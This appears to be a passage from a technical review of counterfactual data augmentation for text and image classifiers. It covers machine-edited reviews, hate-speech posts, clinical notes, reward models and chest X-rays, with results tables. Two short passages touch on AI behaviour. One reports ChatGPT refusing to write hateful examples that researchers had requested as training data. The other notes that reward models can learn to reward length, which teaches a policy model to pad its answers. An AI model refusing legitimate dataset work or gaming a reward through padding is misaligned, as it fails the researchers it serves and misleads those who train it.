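*CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) first retrieves real sentences, then uses them to guide GPT-3, a much larger language model. The retriever was trained on the human-edited film reviews of Kaushik and colleagues. Training pulled the representation of each original review closer to that of its edited copy and pushed it away from paraphrases of the original, so the retriever finds sentences on a similar subject with the opposite sentiment. It searches about 8 million sentences from Amazon, Yelp and IMDb reviews.

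A program then extracts the content words from the retrieved sentences. GPT-3 receives the review, these words, four worked examples and the instructions that Kaushik and colleagues gave their crowd workers. For a review that called a film "the worst movie I've ever seen", the retriever found a sentence about a "spectacular production", and GPT-3 turned "this lamentable 5 minutes of Arnie" into "this spectacular 5 minutes of Arnie".

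The researchers added about 1,700 such edits to the full IMDb training set, an increase of 7%, and fine-tuned DeBERTa, a successor to BERT. Accuracy varied by less than half a point between runs.

| Training data | Tweets | SST-2 | Yelp | Contrast sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb only | 75.3 | 84.6 | 90.0 | 81.4 |
| With human edits | 75.8 | 88.2 | 91.3 | 86.7 |
| With GPT-3 edits, no retrieval | 75.9 | 88.4 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
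| With retrieved sentences, no editing | 74.1 | 88.3 | 91.2 | 79.3 |
| With retrieval and GPT-3 edits | 78.1 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 84.6 |

Retrieval and editing together beat human edits in all three outside tests, by 0.7 to 2.6 points, but lost by 2.1 points on the contrast sets. The Yelp result is the weakest evidence of the three, because the retriever also drew on Yelp reviews. The method still needs human editors, whose work is used to train the retriever.

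In natural language inference, the researchers edited 9,500 MNLI examples, turning entailments into contradictions and vice versa. On HANS, the challenge set with high word overlap, accuracy was 68.2% without edits, 64.4% with GPT-3 edits, and 72.6% when GPT-3 also used retrieved text. Without retrieval, GPT-3 made more easy edits, with about 15% changing a negation, compared with 7% when it had retrieved words. Accuracy on HANS fell to 60.5% when the researchers replaced their retriever with a standard one based on shared words, so the quality of the retrieved text also matters.

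### Why edits with wrong labels can still help

Dixit and colleagues checked 100 of their edits for each task and found that 41% of the film reviews and 40% of the inference examples had the wrong label. It seems odd that such data could beat clean human edits on any test.

The 80%/95% example offers part of the explanation. Suppose the editor fails to change the core feature in a share q of the copies, at random, but every copy gets the opposite label anyway. Each text still appears once with each label, so the attribute matches the label in half of the combined set whatever q is. The core feature matches it in a share of

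0.8 − 0.3q

At q = 40%, that is 68%. The best rule still follows the core feature, as it does at any failure rate below 100%. Only the classifier's confidence is wrong, as with random damage to label-preserving edits.

This calculation assumes unlimited data and random failures. In practice, failures cluster in the texts that are hardest to edit, such as reviews with irony or mixed opinions, and the classifier learns the wrong label for them.

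### Are freer edits better than minimal ones?

Both methods change far more of the text than human editors do. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different text), human edits of film reviews scored 0.16 and those from Dixit and colleagues' method scored 0.51. The researchers attribute their gains to this variety. Joshi and He had found that a narrow range of edits teaches a classifier to ignore core features that the editors leave alone, so a wider range should reduce that problem.

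Freer edits did better in some outside tests, but human edits did better on the contrast sets in both papers. The contrast sets come closer to testing interventions because, like the revised reviews of Kaushik and colleagues, they reverse the link between the label and whatever the editors left unchanged. Experts wrote the contrast sets, and crowd workers edited the training reviews, so human edits probably didn't do better only because the models had learned the editors' habits.

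A loose edit gives weaker protection because the cancellation in label-flipping edits depends on keeping the attribute. Suppose an editor writes a new review with the opposite sentiment and picks the attribute at random. In the 95% example, the attribute then matches the label in half of the copies and in 72.5% of the combined set, compared with 50% of the combined set after an exact edit.

Experiments in *NeuroCounterfactuals* are consistent with this. When the researchers dropped the required phrases and kept only the change of sentiment, accuracy fell on every test except ordinary IMDb reviews. They also generated several edits per sentence and compared training on the most similar with training on the least similar. The most similar edits gave 0.9 points more on the contrast sets, 0.8 on tweets and 0.5 on Amazon, with almost no difference on Yelp. These gaps are small relative to the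 variation between runs, but most of them favor the similar edits.

Retrieval can also lead human editors to make more varied edits. Dixit and colleagues asked crowd workers to edit 200 MNLI examples with and without retrieved sentences. The edits scored 0.77 on the same scale with the sentences and 0.48 without them. The researchers did not train classifiers on these edits, so it isn't clear whether the variety helped.

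### Sexist and hateful posts

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) compared human edits with edits from three language models in *People Make Better Edits*: Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 that makes a requested type of change, such as adding a negation; Flan-T5, a small open model that follows instructions; and ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). They trained RoBERTa on training sets of equal size, in which edits made up half of the hate speech data and a quarter of the sexism data.

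Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits from each program for each task without seeing the originals. The table gives the results for ChatGPT and the combined rate for the other two programs, calculated from the totals. The last rows show the average number of tokens (roughly, words) changed per edit.

| | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT edits that kept the old label | 14% | 42% |
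| Flan-T5 and Polyjuice edits that kept the old label | about 79% | about 84% |
| Tokens changed by people | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| Tokens changed by ChatGPT | 11.6 | 14.5 |
| Tokens changed by Flan-T5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Tokens changed by Polyjuice | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Flan-T5 changed "more" to "less" in "Men are more willing to take risks than women", but the result is just as much a stereotype. ChatGPT changed the label more reliably but rewrote far more of each post than people did.

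Accuracy follows the same order. Classifiers trained on human edits were more accurate on outside datasets than those trained on the original examples alone, for both tasks. ChatGPT's edits worked almost as well as human ones but were worse for hate speech in all five runs. Edits from Polyjuice and Flan-T5 gave poor results. For sexism, a random mixture of human and machine edits worked best.

All the edits to sexist posts were meant to make them harmless, so every failed edit is a sexist post labelled harmless. This pushes the classifier towards missing sexism, whereas the random failures in the calculation above don't push it in either direction.

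Refusals caused another kind of error. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to make a harmless post hateful, it sometimes answered that this would be inappropriate. They filtered these answers out, but some got through, so the training data included polite refusals labelled as hate speech. These were among the hardest examples for the classifier to learn. Sen and colleagues point out that hard-to-learn examples are often mislabelled, which gives researchers an easy way to choose which edits to check first.

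They conclude that people still have to check machine edits. Checking could cost much less than writing the edits. At the $0.15 per check that Kaushik and colleagues paid, each usable ChatGPT edit would cost about $0.17 in checks for sexism and $0.26 for hate speech. The edits that pass would be the easier ones, though, so the hardest posts would still need a human editor.

Another option is to skip the edits and let the language model classify the posts. ChatGPT, given a few examples, often did better than the trained classifiers. But it did poorly on the most recent sexism dataset, which suggests that its training data may have included some of the older test sets.

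These failure rates come from models released between 2021 and 2023. Current models follow instructions better and probably keep the old label less often. The tendency to change too much may be harder to remove, since ChatGPT showed it while the weaker models changed too little.

### Rewriting a note in another caregiver's style

Feder and colleagues needed label-preserving edits, which change the writer's style but keep the diagnosis. To make them, the editor has to learn how a caregiver writes without learning what kind of patients that caregiver sees. The researchers use two methods to separate writing style from patient type.

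One method, matching, rewrites a note in caregiver c's style. The researchers find notes that c wrote about patients with the same label and similar records, then prompt a language model to rewrite the original in the style of those examples. Because the examples describe similar patients, the remaining differences between them and the original should come mostly from c's habits.

The other method, difference-in-differences, comes from economics and compares changes instead of levels. A hospital patient has several notes, often by different people. The researchers represent each note as a vector, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text. They start with patient i, whose last progress note and discharge summary both came from caregiver A. They then find a similar patient j, whose progress note came from A but whose discharge summary came from B. The estimate of the summary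 that B would have written about patient i is

x̂ᵢ(B) = (i's progress note) + (j's summary − j's progress note)

Suppose a vector has only two numbers, one for severity of illness and one for wordiness. Patient i's progress note is (2, 5). Patient j's notes change from (3, 5) to (3, 1) when B takes over, a difference of (0, −4). Adding this difference to i's note gives an estimate of (2, 1), which keeps i's severity and has B's brevity.

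The method assumes that the change between notes depends only on the new writer and the patient's records. If j also recovered between the two notes, so that the second note's summary was (1, 1), the change would be (−2, −4), and i's estimated summary would describe a healthy patient. Matching on medications and laboratory results makes this less likely, but patients with similar records can still recover at different speeds.

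Feder and colleagues based their main clinical results on this vector arithmetic, not on rewritten text, so the results are better evidence for the causal reasoning than for language models as editors.

### Results on notes from other hospitals

The researchers trained PubMedBERT, a version of BERT for biomedical text, on the MIMIC-III notes from a Boston hospital. In one task, the model had to find medical conditions in notes from other institutions. Compared with ordinary training, training with the edits raised precision, the share of its findings that were correct, by more than 7 points, and recall, the share of conditions it found, by more than 8 points. Training with the edits also outperformed reweighting and three other methods for training robust models.

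A third task, finding remaining private information in notes, has exact figures for both hospitals. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall.

| Training | Boston notes | Notes from another source |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| Naive generation | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| Edits based on matched patients | 79.7 | 71.9 |

Naive generation, in which a language model writes more examples without any matching, scored best on the training hospital's notes and worst on notes from other hospitals. The same happened when the task was dividing notes into sections. When the task was finding medical conditions, naive generation beat ordinary training on notes from other hospitals but did worse than every method designed for robustness. Adding text that resembles the training data seems to help mainly on similar notes.

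In the table, the edits beat reweighting by only 1.9 points. These results also measure out-of-domain accuracy, so they don't show how well a model would perform under the worst rota.

An example in the paper's appendix shows what can go wrong when a language model rewrites text. GPT-4 invented a discharge summary for a 58-year-old man with pneumonia and a history of hypertension, then rewrote it in the style of a different doctor. The rewritten version describes him as "middle-aged" and leaves out the hypertension and the first chest X-ray. If the task were to detect hypertension, the copy would keep its positive label but contain no evidence for it. A terse doctor might really omit these details. In that case the edit would be faithful, but the assumption that every note contains the core feature would fail.

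### Restaurant reviews with a planted correlation

Feder and colleagues tested rewriting by GPT-4 on 1,755 restaurant reviews from CEBaB, a public dataset. The label was whether the overall rating was at least 3 out of 5, and the spurious attribute was whether the review discussed the food. They selected reviews so that the two had a correlation of 0.72 in the training data but not in the test data. They used logistic regression on word counts as the classifier.

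They compared three ways of using GPT-4:

- Naive generation paired reviews at random and rewrote one in the style of the other, which gave 1,000 new reviews.
- Conditional generation paired reviews that had the same ratings, which gave 926.
- The researchers' own method paired reviews that had the same food rating and overall rating but differed in whether they discussed the food, which gave 2,537.

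| Training data | Accuracy, no planted correlation | Accuracy, planted correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Reweighting | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| Naive generation | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Conditional generation | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Edits that change whether the review discusses food | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The edits recovered about half of the accuracy that the planted correlation had removed. There were at most 755 test reviews, so each figure has a standard error of almost two points. The gap between 0.64 and 0.75 is too large to be chance, but the gap between 0.68 and 0.70 could be. The method had more new reviews than conditional generation, which may also explain part of its lead.

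Naive generation made the classifier worse even without the planted correlation. The prompt in the paper's appendix may explain why. In it, GPT-4 is told to rewrite a review so that its score matches that of another review. This does no harm if the two have the same overall rating. With random pairs, the rewrite can turn a good review into a bad one, and the copy would be mislabelled if the researchers kept the old label.

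### Reward models

The same two kinds of edit can train reward models. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, one of which a person preferred. If d is the score of the preferred answer minus the score of the other, training minimises

log(1 + exp(−d))

which is small when the preferred answer scores much higher. People may prefer longer answers because these tend to contain more correct information. The model can then learn to reward length itself, and a language model that trains on its scores learns to pad.

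*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds edited answers to the training pairs. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers so that they differ in one of these qualities. This is like a label-flipping edit, because the change decides which answer should win. Other pairs differ mainly in superficial properties and count as ties, which corresponds to a label-preserving edit. The natural loss for a tie is the average over both possible winners:

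½ · log(1 + exp(−d)) + ½ · log(1 + exp(d))

This is lowest at d = 0, so training pushes the two scores together, much like the penalty on paired copies.

Errors by the editor can undo the benefit here too. Suppose the better answer is longer in 80% of the human pairs. If a language model improves answers mostly by adding to them, the better answer might be longer in 95% of the edited pairs. Combining equal numbers of both would raise the overall share to 87.5%, strengthening the link between length and quality. Labeling a concise answer and a padded version of it as a tie counteracts this, but such ties protect only against the superficial properties that the rewriting varies.

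## Have edited and generated images made vision models more robust?

Changing one attribute of a photograph usually means changing thousands of pixels, whereas a few words can be enough in a text. Researchers therefore have to cut the picture into parts or use a model that can redraw it with one attribute changed. In many experiments, classifiers trained on such images have relied less on colours, backgrounds and camera positions. In some of these experiments, newly generated images worked about as well as edited ones, which suggests that the benefit comes mainly from breaking the link between attribute and label.

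### Early methods: building images from parts

Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, split the drawing of an image among three neural networks. One draws the object's outline as a mask m, with values near 1 inside the object and near 0 outside. The second supplies the object's texture f, and the third supplies the background b. The finished image is, pixel by pixel,

image = m · f + (1 − m) · b

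Each network receives its own class label. If all three receive "ostrich", the image shows an ordinary ostrich. If the labels differ, it might show the outline of an ostrich with the texture of a strawberry against the sea.

Sauer and Geiger tested the method on handwritten digits whose colours or textures predicted the digit in training but not in the test. On the hardest versions, ordinary training gave chance accuracy of about 10%, and training with the recombined images raised it above 80%. Extra images from an ordinary generator, which copies the link between digit and colour, left accuracy near chance. The gain therefore came from the intervention, not the number of images.

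This method is now mainly of historical interest. Reddy and colleagues later found that, on their own coloured digits, images from these three networks lowered accuracy, while images from a diffusion model raised it.

Other early work replaced parts of existing photographs. Zhou, Wu and Ng (2023), in *Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning*, credit Chang and colleagues with two such procedures that weakened the link between background and label. But Zhou and colleagues argue that spurious attributes are hard to identify and that extra images slow training, so they edit the classifier's internal representation instead. If the training photographs of dogs rarely show water, the classifier may mistake a swimming dog for a drake. The method shifts the representation of the dog photograph towards the average representation of drakes and keeps the label "dog". The shift is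 larger for photographs that the classifier places close to drakes. However, the average drake representation reflects the bird as well as the water, so the shift changes more than the spurious attribute.

### Which parts of the background should change?

The simplest way to change a background is to cut out the subject and paste it into another image. For example, an animal from one wildlife photograph can be pasted into an empty frame from another camera. Using frames from any camera removes all the information in the original background, including the habitat, which helps to identify species even at new cameras. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) therefore pasted each animal only into frames from cameras that had photographed the same species. This changes incidental details of the scene but mostly keeps the habitat.

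Their analysis uses a linear model in which some of the features that differ between cameras are core features and the others are spurious. A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a model already reads the animal correctly and has to learn weights for 25 background features. Five describe the habitat and matter everywhere, and 20 are incidental. Each feature has one value per camera, so D cameras supply only D independent observations, however many photographs each one takes. If the features are independent with variance 1, and the remaining noise also has variance 1, a least-squares fit with p free weights has an expected extra squared error at a new camera of

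p / (D − p − 1)

Randomising a feature many times forces its weight to zero, so randomising all 25 features removes both the sampling error and the habitat's contribution, which is 1 in this example.

| Training | Free weights | Extra error with 50 cameras | Extra error with 500 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 25 | 1.04 | 0.05 |
| Incidental features randomised | 5 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| All background features randomised | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

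The incidental features do harm here because they match the labels by chance across a few cameras. Targeted edits help most when there are few cameras. Randomising everything is worse than no edits once there are enough cameras to learn the true weights. Ordinary augmentations such as flips don't help because they leave all 25 features in place.

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets and measured average performance in new domains. For wildlife photographs, they tested on images from new cameras. For slides of lymph node tissue, which differ in stain colour between hospitals, they varied the colour and tested on a new hospital. For bird calls, they pasted the calls onto background noise from the same region. They beat the best earlier results by 3.2 points on wildlife and 15.2 points on tissue, with a gain in between for bird calls.

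The paper mainly compares kinds of augmentation with each other, not with group-robust training, which directly targets the worst group's error. But this comparison separates the effect of the intervention from the effect of adding images, because pasting onto matching backgrounds and pasting onto any background can produce the same number of images.

### Redrawing an image with one attribute changed

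Diffusion models and the closely related flow models learn to turn random noise into an image in many small steps, guided by a description such as a class label. They can also edit an existing image. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, describe a procedure that follows Pearl's steps of abduction, action and prediction:

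1. A network compresses the X-ray into a smaller set of numbers.
2. The flow model runs backwards from the compressed X-ray, using the patient's real attributes, until it reaches the noise that would have produced this image. The noise stands for everything specific to the patient that the attributes don't describe.
3. The editor changes one attribute, such as the direction from which the X-ray was taken.
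4. The flow model runs forwards from the same noise with the new attribute, and a decoder turns the result into a picture.

Xing and colleagues adapted a model trained on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, to another collection, NIH-14. After training on only 5% of the NIH-14 training images, the adapted model changed the view successfully in 99.3% of cases, compared with 68.4% for a model trained from scratch on the same images.

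Other attributes were harder to edit, or to keep unchanged during other edits. The label in the main experiments is pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. When the researchers edited only the view, a separate classifier's prediction for effusion matched the original in just 72.6% of cases. Some mismatches must be the classifier's own errors, but the edits probably also added or removed signs of disease. When the researchers tried to change the effusion itself, the measured success rate varied from 32.0% to 47.2% depending on which of six other classifiers was used to assess the same images, so a single classifier is a poor basis for claims about an editor's accuracy.

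### Edited X-rays and freshly sampled ones

Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, tested whether generated images need to be edits of real ones. They selected training X-rays from CheXpert so that a share b of the men were healthy and the same share of the women had effusion. At b = 0.95, a classifier could be right 95% of the time from sex alone. A generative model trained on the same biased data then produced one new image per original, with the proportions reversed. In the combined set, half of the men and half of the women were healthy, so sex no longer predicted the disease.

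In one version, the generator edited real X-rays, and in the other, it generated X-rays of imaginary patients from random noise. With perfect generators and unlimited data, the two should work equally well, because the proof for exact edits doesn't require an image to have a real counterpart.

The researchers measured AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a sick patient above a healthy one, on test data without the planted link. They also repeated the experiment with most of the labels hidden. The table shows some of the AUC results, in per cent.

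| Labels available | Bias level b | Originals only | With freshly sampled images | With edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5 (no link) | 91.4 | 91.8 | 91.6 |
| 100% | 0.9 | 85.1 | 83.5 | 85.0 |
| 100% | 0.95 | 81.8 | 83.1 | 84.3 |
| 1% | 0.5 (no link) | 78.3 | 87.2 | 83.7 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 74.7 | 79.0 | 77.7 |
| 1% | 0.95 | 72.8 | 76.2 | 74.7 |

Edited images did slightly better than sampled ones when all labels were available, but worse when labels were scarce. Across all 21 combinations of label share and bias level, scores averaged 78.9 with original images only, 82.3 with sampled images and 81.7 with edited ones. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the edited images looked more realistic and the sampled ones were more varied, since editing can only modify images of patients already in the data.

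The originals-only classifier was trained on half as many images as the others, so the gains mix the effect of the intervention with the effect of more data. The rows with b = 0.5 help separate the two, because there the attribute and the label are not linked. With all labels, generated images added at most 0.4 points when there was no link and up to 2.5 at b = 0.95, which is consistent with an effect of the intervention. With 1% of the labels, they added more without a link (5.4 to 8.9 points) than with a strong one (1.9 to 3.4), so most of that gain probably came from the additional training images.

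With all labels and b = 0.9, neither type of image helped. When sex and disease were perfectly linked, the AUC was close to chance, at 50.3% without generated images and 52.7% with edited ones. The generator then had no training examples of healthy women or sick men, so it had little basis for producing images of them.

An editor must also decide what else should change along with the edited attribute. Ibrahim and colleagues compared three rules: keep all the other variables fixed, update them according to their statistical associations, or update only those that the edited variable causes. The table uses the third rule. The second rule strengthens the link between age and disease. If an editor changes a patient from sick to healthy, this rule also makes the patient younger, because healthy patients in the data tend to be younger.

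The effect appeared in tests on MIMIC, a set of X-rays from a different hospital. The gap in AUC between the best and worst age groups was 8.7 points for classifiers trained only on original images. Edited images reduced it to 6.7 points with the causal rule and only to 7.7 with the statistical one. But the causal rule depends on a correct graph. Reversing the graph's arrows in a test on coloured digits made the causal rule do as badly as the worse of the other two in each case.

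On MIMIC, edited images raised the overall AUC from 87.3% to 89.7%, and sampled images raised it to 89.2%. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't compare either method with group-robust training or report accuracy for the worst-performing group defined by sex and disease.

### Auditing a model with a second generator

Xing and colleagues introduced a correlation between disease and X-ray view by selecting about 5,000 to 6,000 training images from NIH-14 at ten bias levels. In the PA view, the beam enters from the back and the patient usually stands, while in the AP view, it enters from the front and the patient often lies down. The bias level is roughly the share of effusion cases that have the PA view. At level 0.95, effusion appeared in 81.0% of the PA images and 0.6% of the AP images.

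They then changed the view of each test image and counted how often the classifier's prediction changed. This rate rose from 11% at the lowest bias level to 47% at the highest. Simple changes such as flips and small shifts didn't produce the same rise, so the classifier was reacting to the view and not just to any change in the image.

Across the ten models, AUC on real images ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. Xing and colleagues conclude that standard accuracy metrics miss the problem without an unbiased test set. Their figures support this less clearly, because AUC fell as the bias increased. On images selected like the most biased training set, the view alone would give an AUC of about 0.96. The models scored much lower on the test images, which suggests that the link between view and label was weaker there and that the loss was partly visible in the AUC.

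The researchers next tried to remove the shortcut by adding a copy of each training X-ray with the view changed. Such an experiment can be circular if the same generator makes both the training images and the test images. Suppose the view affects both the position of the shoulder blades and the apparent size of the heart, but the generator changes only the shoulder blades. Training on its edits teaches the classifier to ignore the shoulder blades. In an audit with the same generator, no predictions change, yet the classifier still uses the size of the heart and would give different answers for real X-rays in the two views. The classifier might also learn to recognise traces the generator leaves in its images, which would make the audit results look just as good.

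Xing and colleagues therefore used one generator for training and another for the audit. They adapted only the flow model of the training generator to NIH-14. For the auditing generator, they also adapted the network that compresses and reconstructs the images, which made it much better at reproducing the original X-ray. The appendix explains this separation, but according to the main text, the auditing generator also produced the training images.

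The table gives the percentage of predictions that changed with the view and, in the last column, the AUC on real images at the highest bias level. The last three methods used training sets twice the size of the original.

| Training data | Changed, bias 0.50 | Changed, bias 0.75 | Changed, bias 0.95 | AUC on real images, bias 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 7.0 | 25.3 | 59.3 | 0.703 |
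| Rare combinations repeated | 21.4 | 30.7 | 46.8 | 0.734 |
| Crops, rotations and similar changes | 8.8 | 26.3 | 65.5 | 0.714 |
| X-rays with the view changed | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.5 | 0.712 |

Adding the same number of images without an intervention on the view had little effect or a much smaller one, so the reduction came from the edits. But the large improvement appeared only on generated images. On real images, the edits didn't improve the AUC, and at the highest bias level the gap in AUC between AP and PA images was 0.071 after the edits, compared with 0.030 after simple repetition. These gaps varied considerably between runs.

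Two generators of the same design, adapted to the same X-rays, can also fail to change the same features. If neither changes the apparent size of the heart, the audit will miss a classifier that relies on it. A generator with a different design and training set would give a stronger check, and pairs of real X-rays of the same patient in both views would be better still. The low change rate is also easier to achieve when disease is rare, since a classifier that labels every patient healthy never changes its prediction. The study has no group-robust baseline, although repeating rare combinations is a simple way of balancing groups.

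### Balancing groups that nobody has labelled

The methods so far require someone to name the spurious attribute, which *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) tries to avoid. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, to represent each training image as a vector, then groups similar images within each class. Images with the same background often end up in the same cluster, though some clusters reflect pose or lighting instead.

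Each cluster gets its own new word. The researchers fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion with prompts such as "a photo of" followed by the class and the cluster's word, so that the word comes to stand for whatever the cluster's images share. After merging clusters with nearly identical words, they generate as many images as there are in the training set and choose clusters with probability proportional to

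1 / (number of training images in the cluster)

These are new images, not edits, as in the sampling method that Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

The rule can balance a dataset very well if the clusters match the true groups. The Waterbirds dataset has 3,498 land birds on land, 184 land birds on water, 56 water birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water. With exactly one cluster per group, the rule would generate about 56, 1,063, 3,491 and 185 new images respectively. Water birds would then make up about half of the combined images on each background. In practice, Luo and colleagues found about 39 merged clusters, so the balance was only approximate.

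They also generated a small set with equal numbers of images from every cluster and used it to retrain only the classifier's last layer. This is a variant of deep feature reweighting (DFR), which normally uses real images with known groups. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent on Waterbirds, on the hair-colour task with celebrity photographs (CelebA), and on MetaShift, where the task is to tell cats from dogs in different surroundings. GroupDRO, a group-robust method, gives extra weight in training to groups with high loss.

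| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| With untargeted generated images | 70.5 | 44.1 | 65.6 |
| With cluster-targeted images | 77.5 | 49.8 | 70.3 |
| Originals, last layer retrained on balanced generated images | 88.6 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Cluster-targeted images and retrained last layer (SAGE) | 89.5 | 85.7 | 79.1 |
| DFR with group labels | 92.9 | 88.3 | 72.8 |
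| GroupDRO with group labels | 89.9 | 88.9 | not reported |

Adding the same number of untargeted images gave almost no benefit, so quantity doesn't explain the gains from targeted images. Targeted images alone had a modest effect, measured in one run per dataset, and the results of ordinary training varied by about four points between runs on Waterbirds.

Most of the improvement came from retraining the last layer on a few hundred balanced images, which suggests that the network had already learned to represent the bird and mainly needed a better final classifier. The figures for this step are the best of three set sizes. On Waterbirds, the other two gave 84.1% and 85.9%, so 88.6% is probably optimistic.

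Methods with group labels still did better on Waterbirds and CelebA. Luo and colleagues report that retraining on CelebA reached 82.6% with their generated images and 62.8% with real, manually balanced ones. But their version of DFR omitted the repeated sampling and regularisation of the standard method, and standard DFR reached 88.3%. The clusters might protect against attributes other than those that define these groups, though the study did not test this.

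### Keeping only the edits that leave the class unchanged

An editor that changes hair colour when asked to change sex produces mislabelled images. One solution is to check whether each edit changed the true class. Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, generate edits meant to flip a classifier's prediction and use a "teacher" for this check. For example, if a classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women, changing a blond woman into a blond man may flip its prediction to "not blond". If the hair is still blond, the teacher accepts the image, and the classifier then trains on it with the label "blond". If the edit darkened the hair, the teacher discards the image.

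This procedure keeps edits that preserve the label and concentrates on those that the classifier gets wrong. It can correct the classifier with far fewer images than a full set of edited copies would require, but it can only fix mistakes that the edits trigger.

The edits start from an existing vision model such as CLIP, which turns an image into a vector z. The researchers look for directions v in this space that correspond to single properties. A later and longer paper, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, moves the image along one direction at a time:

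z′ = z + (c′ − c) · v

Here c measures how strongly the image has the property, and c′ is the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. This limit keeps the edit within the range that the data support. A diffusion model then decodes z′ together with a noise code that preserves details of the original image.

Bender and Morik compared the method with group-robust training on two tasks in which a spurious attribute matched the label in 98% of training images. In Square, a synthetic task, the classifier judges the brightness of a small square, and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background. In the other, it judges whether a person has blond hair, and the spurious attribute is sex. The table shows average group accuracy (%), which gives equal weight to every combination of label and attribute.

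| Method | Blond hair | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 74.3 | 51.1 |
| GroupDRO | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| DFR | 77.5 | 52.1 |
| P-ClArC, which removes a known artefact's direction from the network | 74.4 | 78.6 |
| Edits filtered by a teacher | 78.3 | 91.9 |

The lead on the synthetic task is large. On the blond-hair task, the method beat DFR by 0.8 points on 1,000 test images, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither paper's main comparison reports results for the worst group separately.

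The later paper measures gain, the share of the remaining error that a correction removes, so an improvement from 50% to 75% accuracy is a gain of 50%. With 800 training edits and 200 validation edits, the average gain was 77.0% on Square, 35.5% on blond hair and 35.0% on detecting tumours in tissue slides, where the hospital was the spurious attribute. The tissue result varied by 10 points between runs.

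The researchers ran no control with the same number of ordinary images. But when they used edits from other generators in the same procedure, the gain on blond hair was much lower, for example 13.1% for FastDiME and 5.0% for an earlier diffusion autoencoder, which suggests that the quality of the edits mattered and not their number. For a simple classifier on the vision model's vectors, removing the spurious direction from those vectors gave a gain of 22.6% on blond hair, compared with 70.6% for the filtered edits. Bender and colleagues suggest that vision models store the same property in several directions, so removing one leaves the others, while an edited image changes all of them.

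The weak point in these results is the teacher, which by default is another classifier trained on data without the spurious link. Anyone who has such a classifier could use it instead of repairing the first one. A more realistic option, also tested, is for a person to look at a collage of before-and-after pictures for each direction and decide once whether that direction changes the class. With 10 directions, 5 classifiers and 100 edits for each pairing, this would take 10 decisions instead of 5,000. On Square, the person did as well as the automatic teacher, with gains of 80.1% and 79.2%. On blond hair, using a person reduced the gain from 32.7% to 20.9%, because the directions there mix several properties and one decision covers every edit along a direction.

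The later paper also uses the edits to search for spurious attributes that nobody had listed. For a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars in ImageNet photographs, the researchers ranked thousands of candidate directions by how often an edit along each one changed the prediction. One high-ranking direction corresponded to a view down railway tracks, and training on edits along it raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. However, the classifier had made only two errors on the 45 test photographs with tracks before this training. The edits also often redrew the whole scene instead of adding only tracks, so some of the improvement may come from other changes in the pictures.
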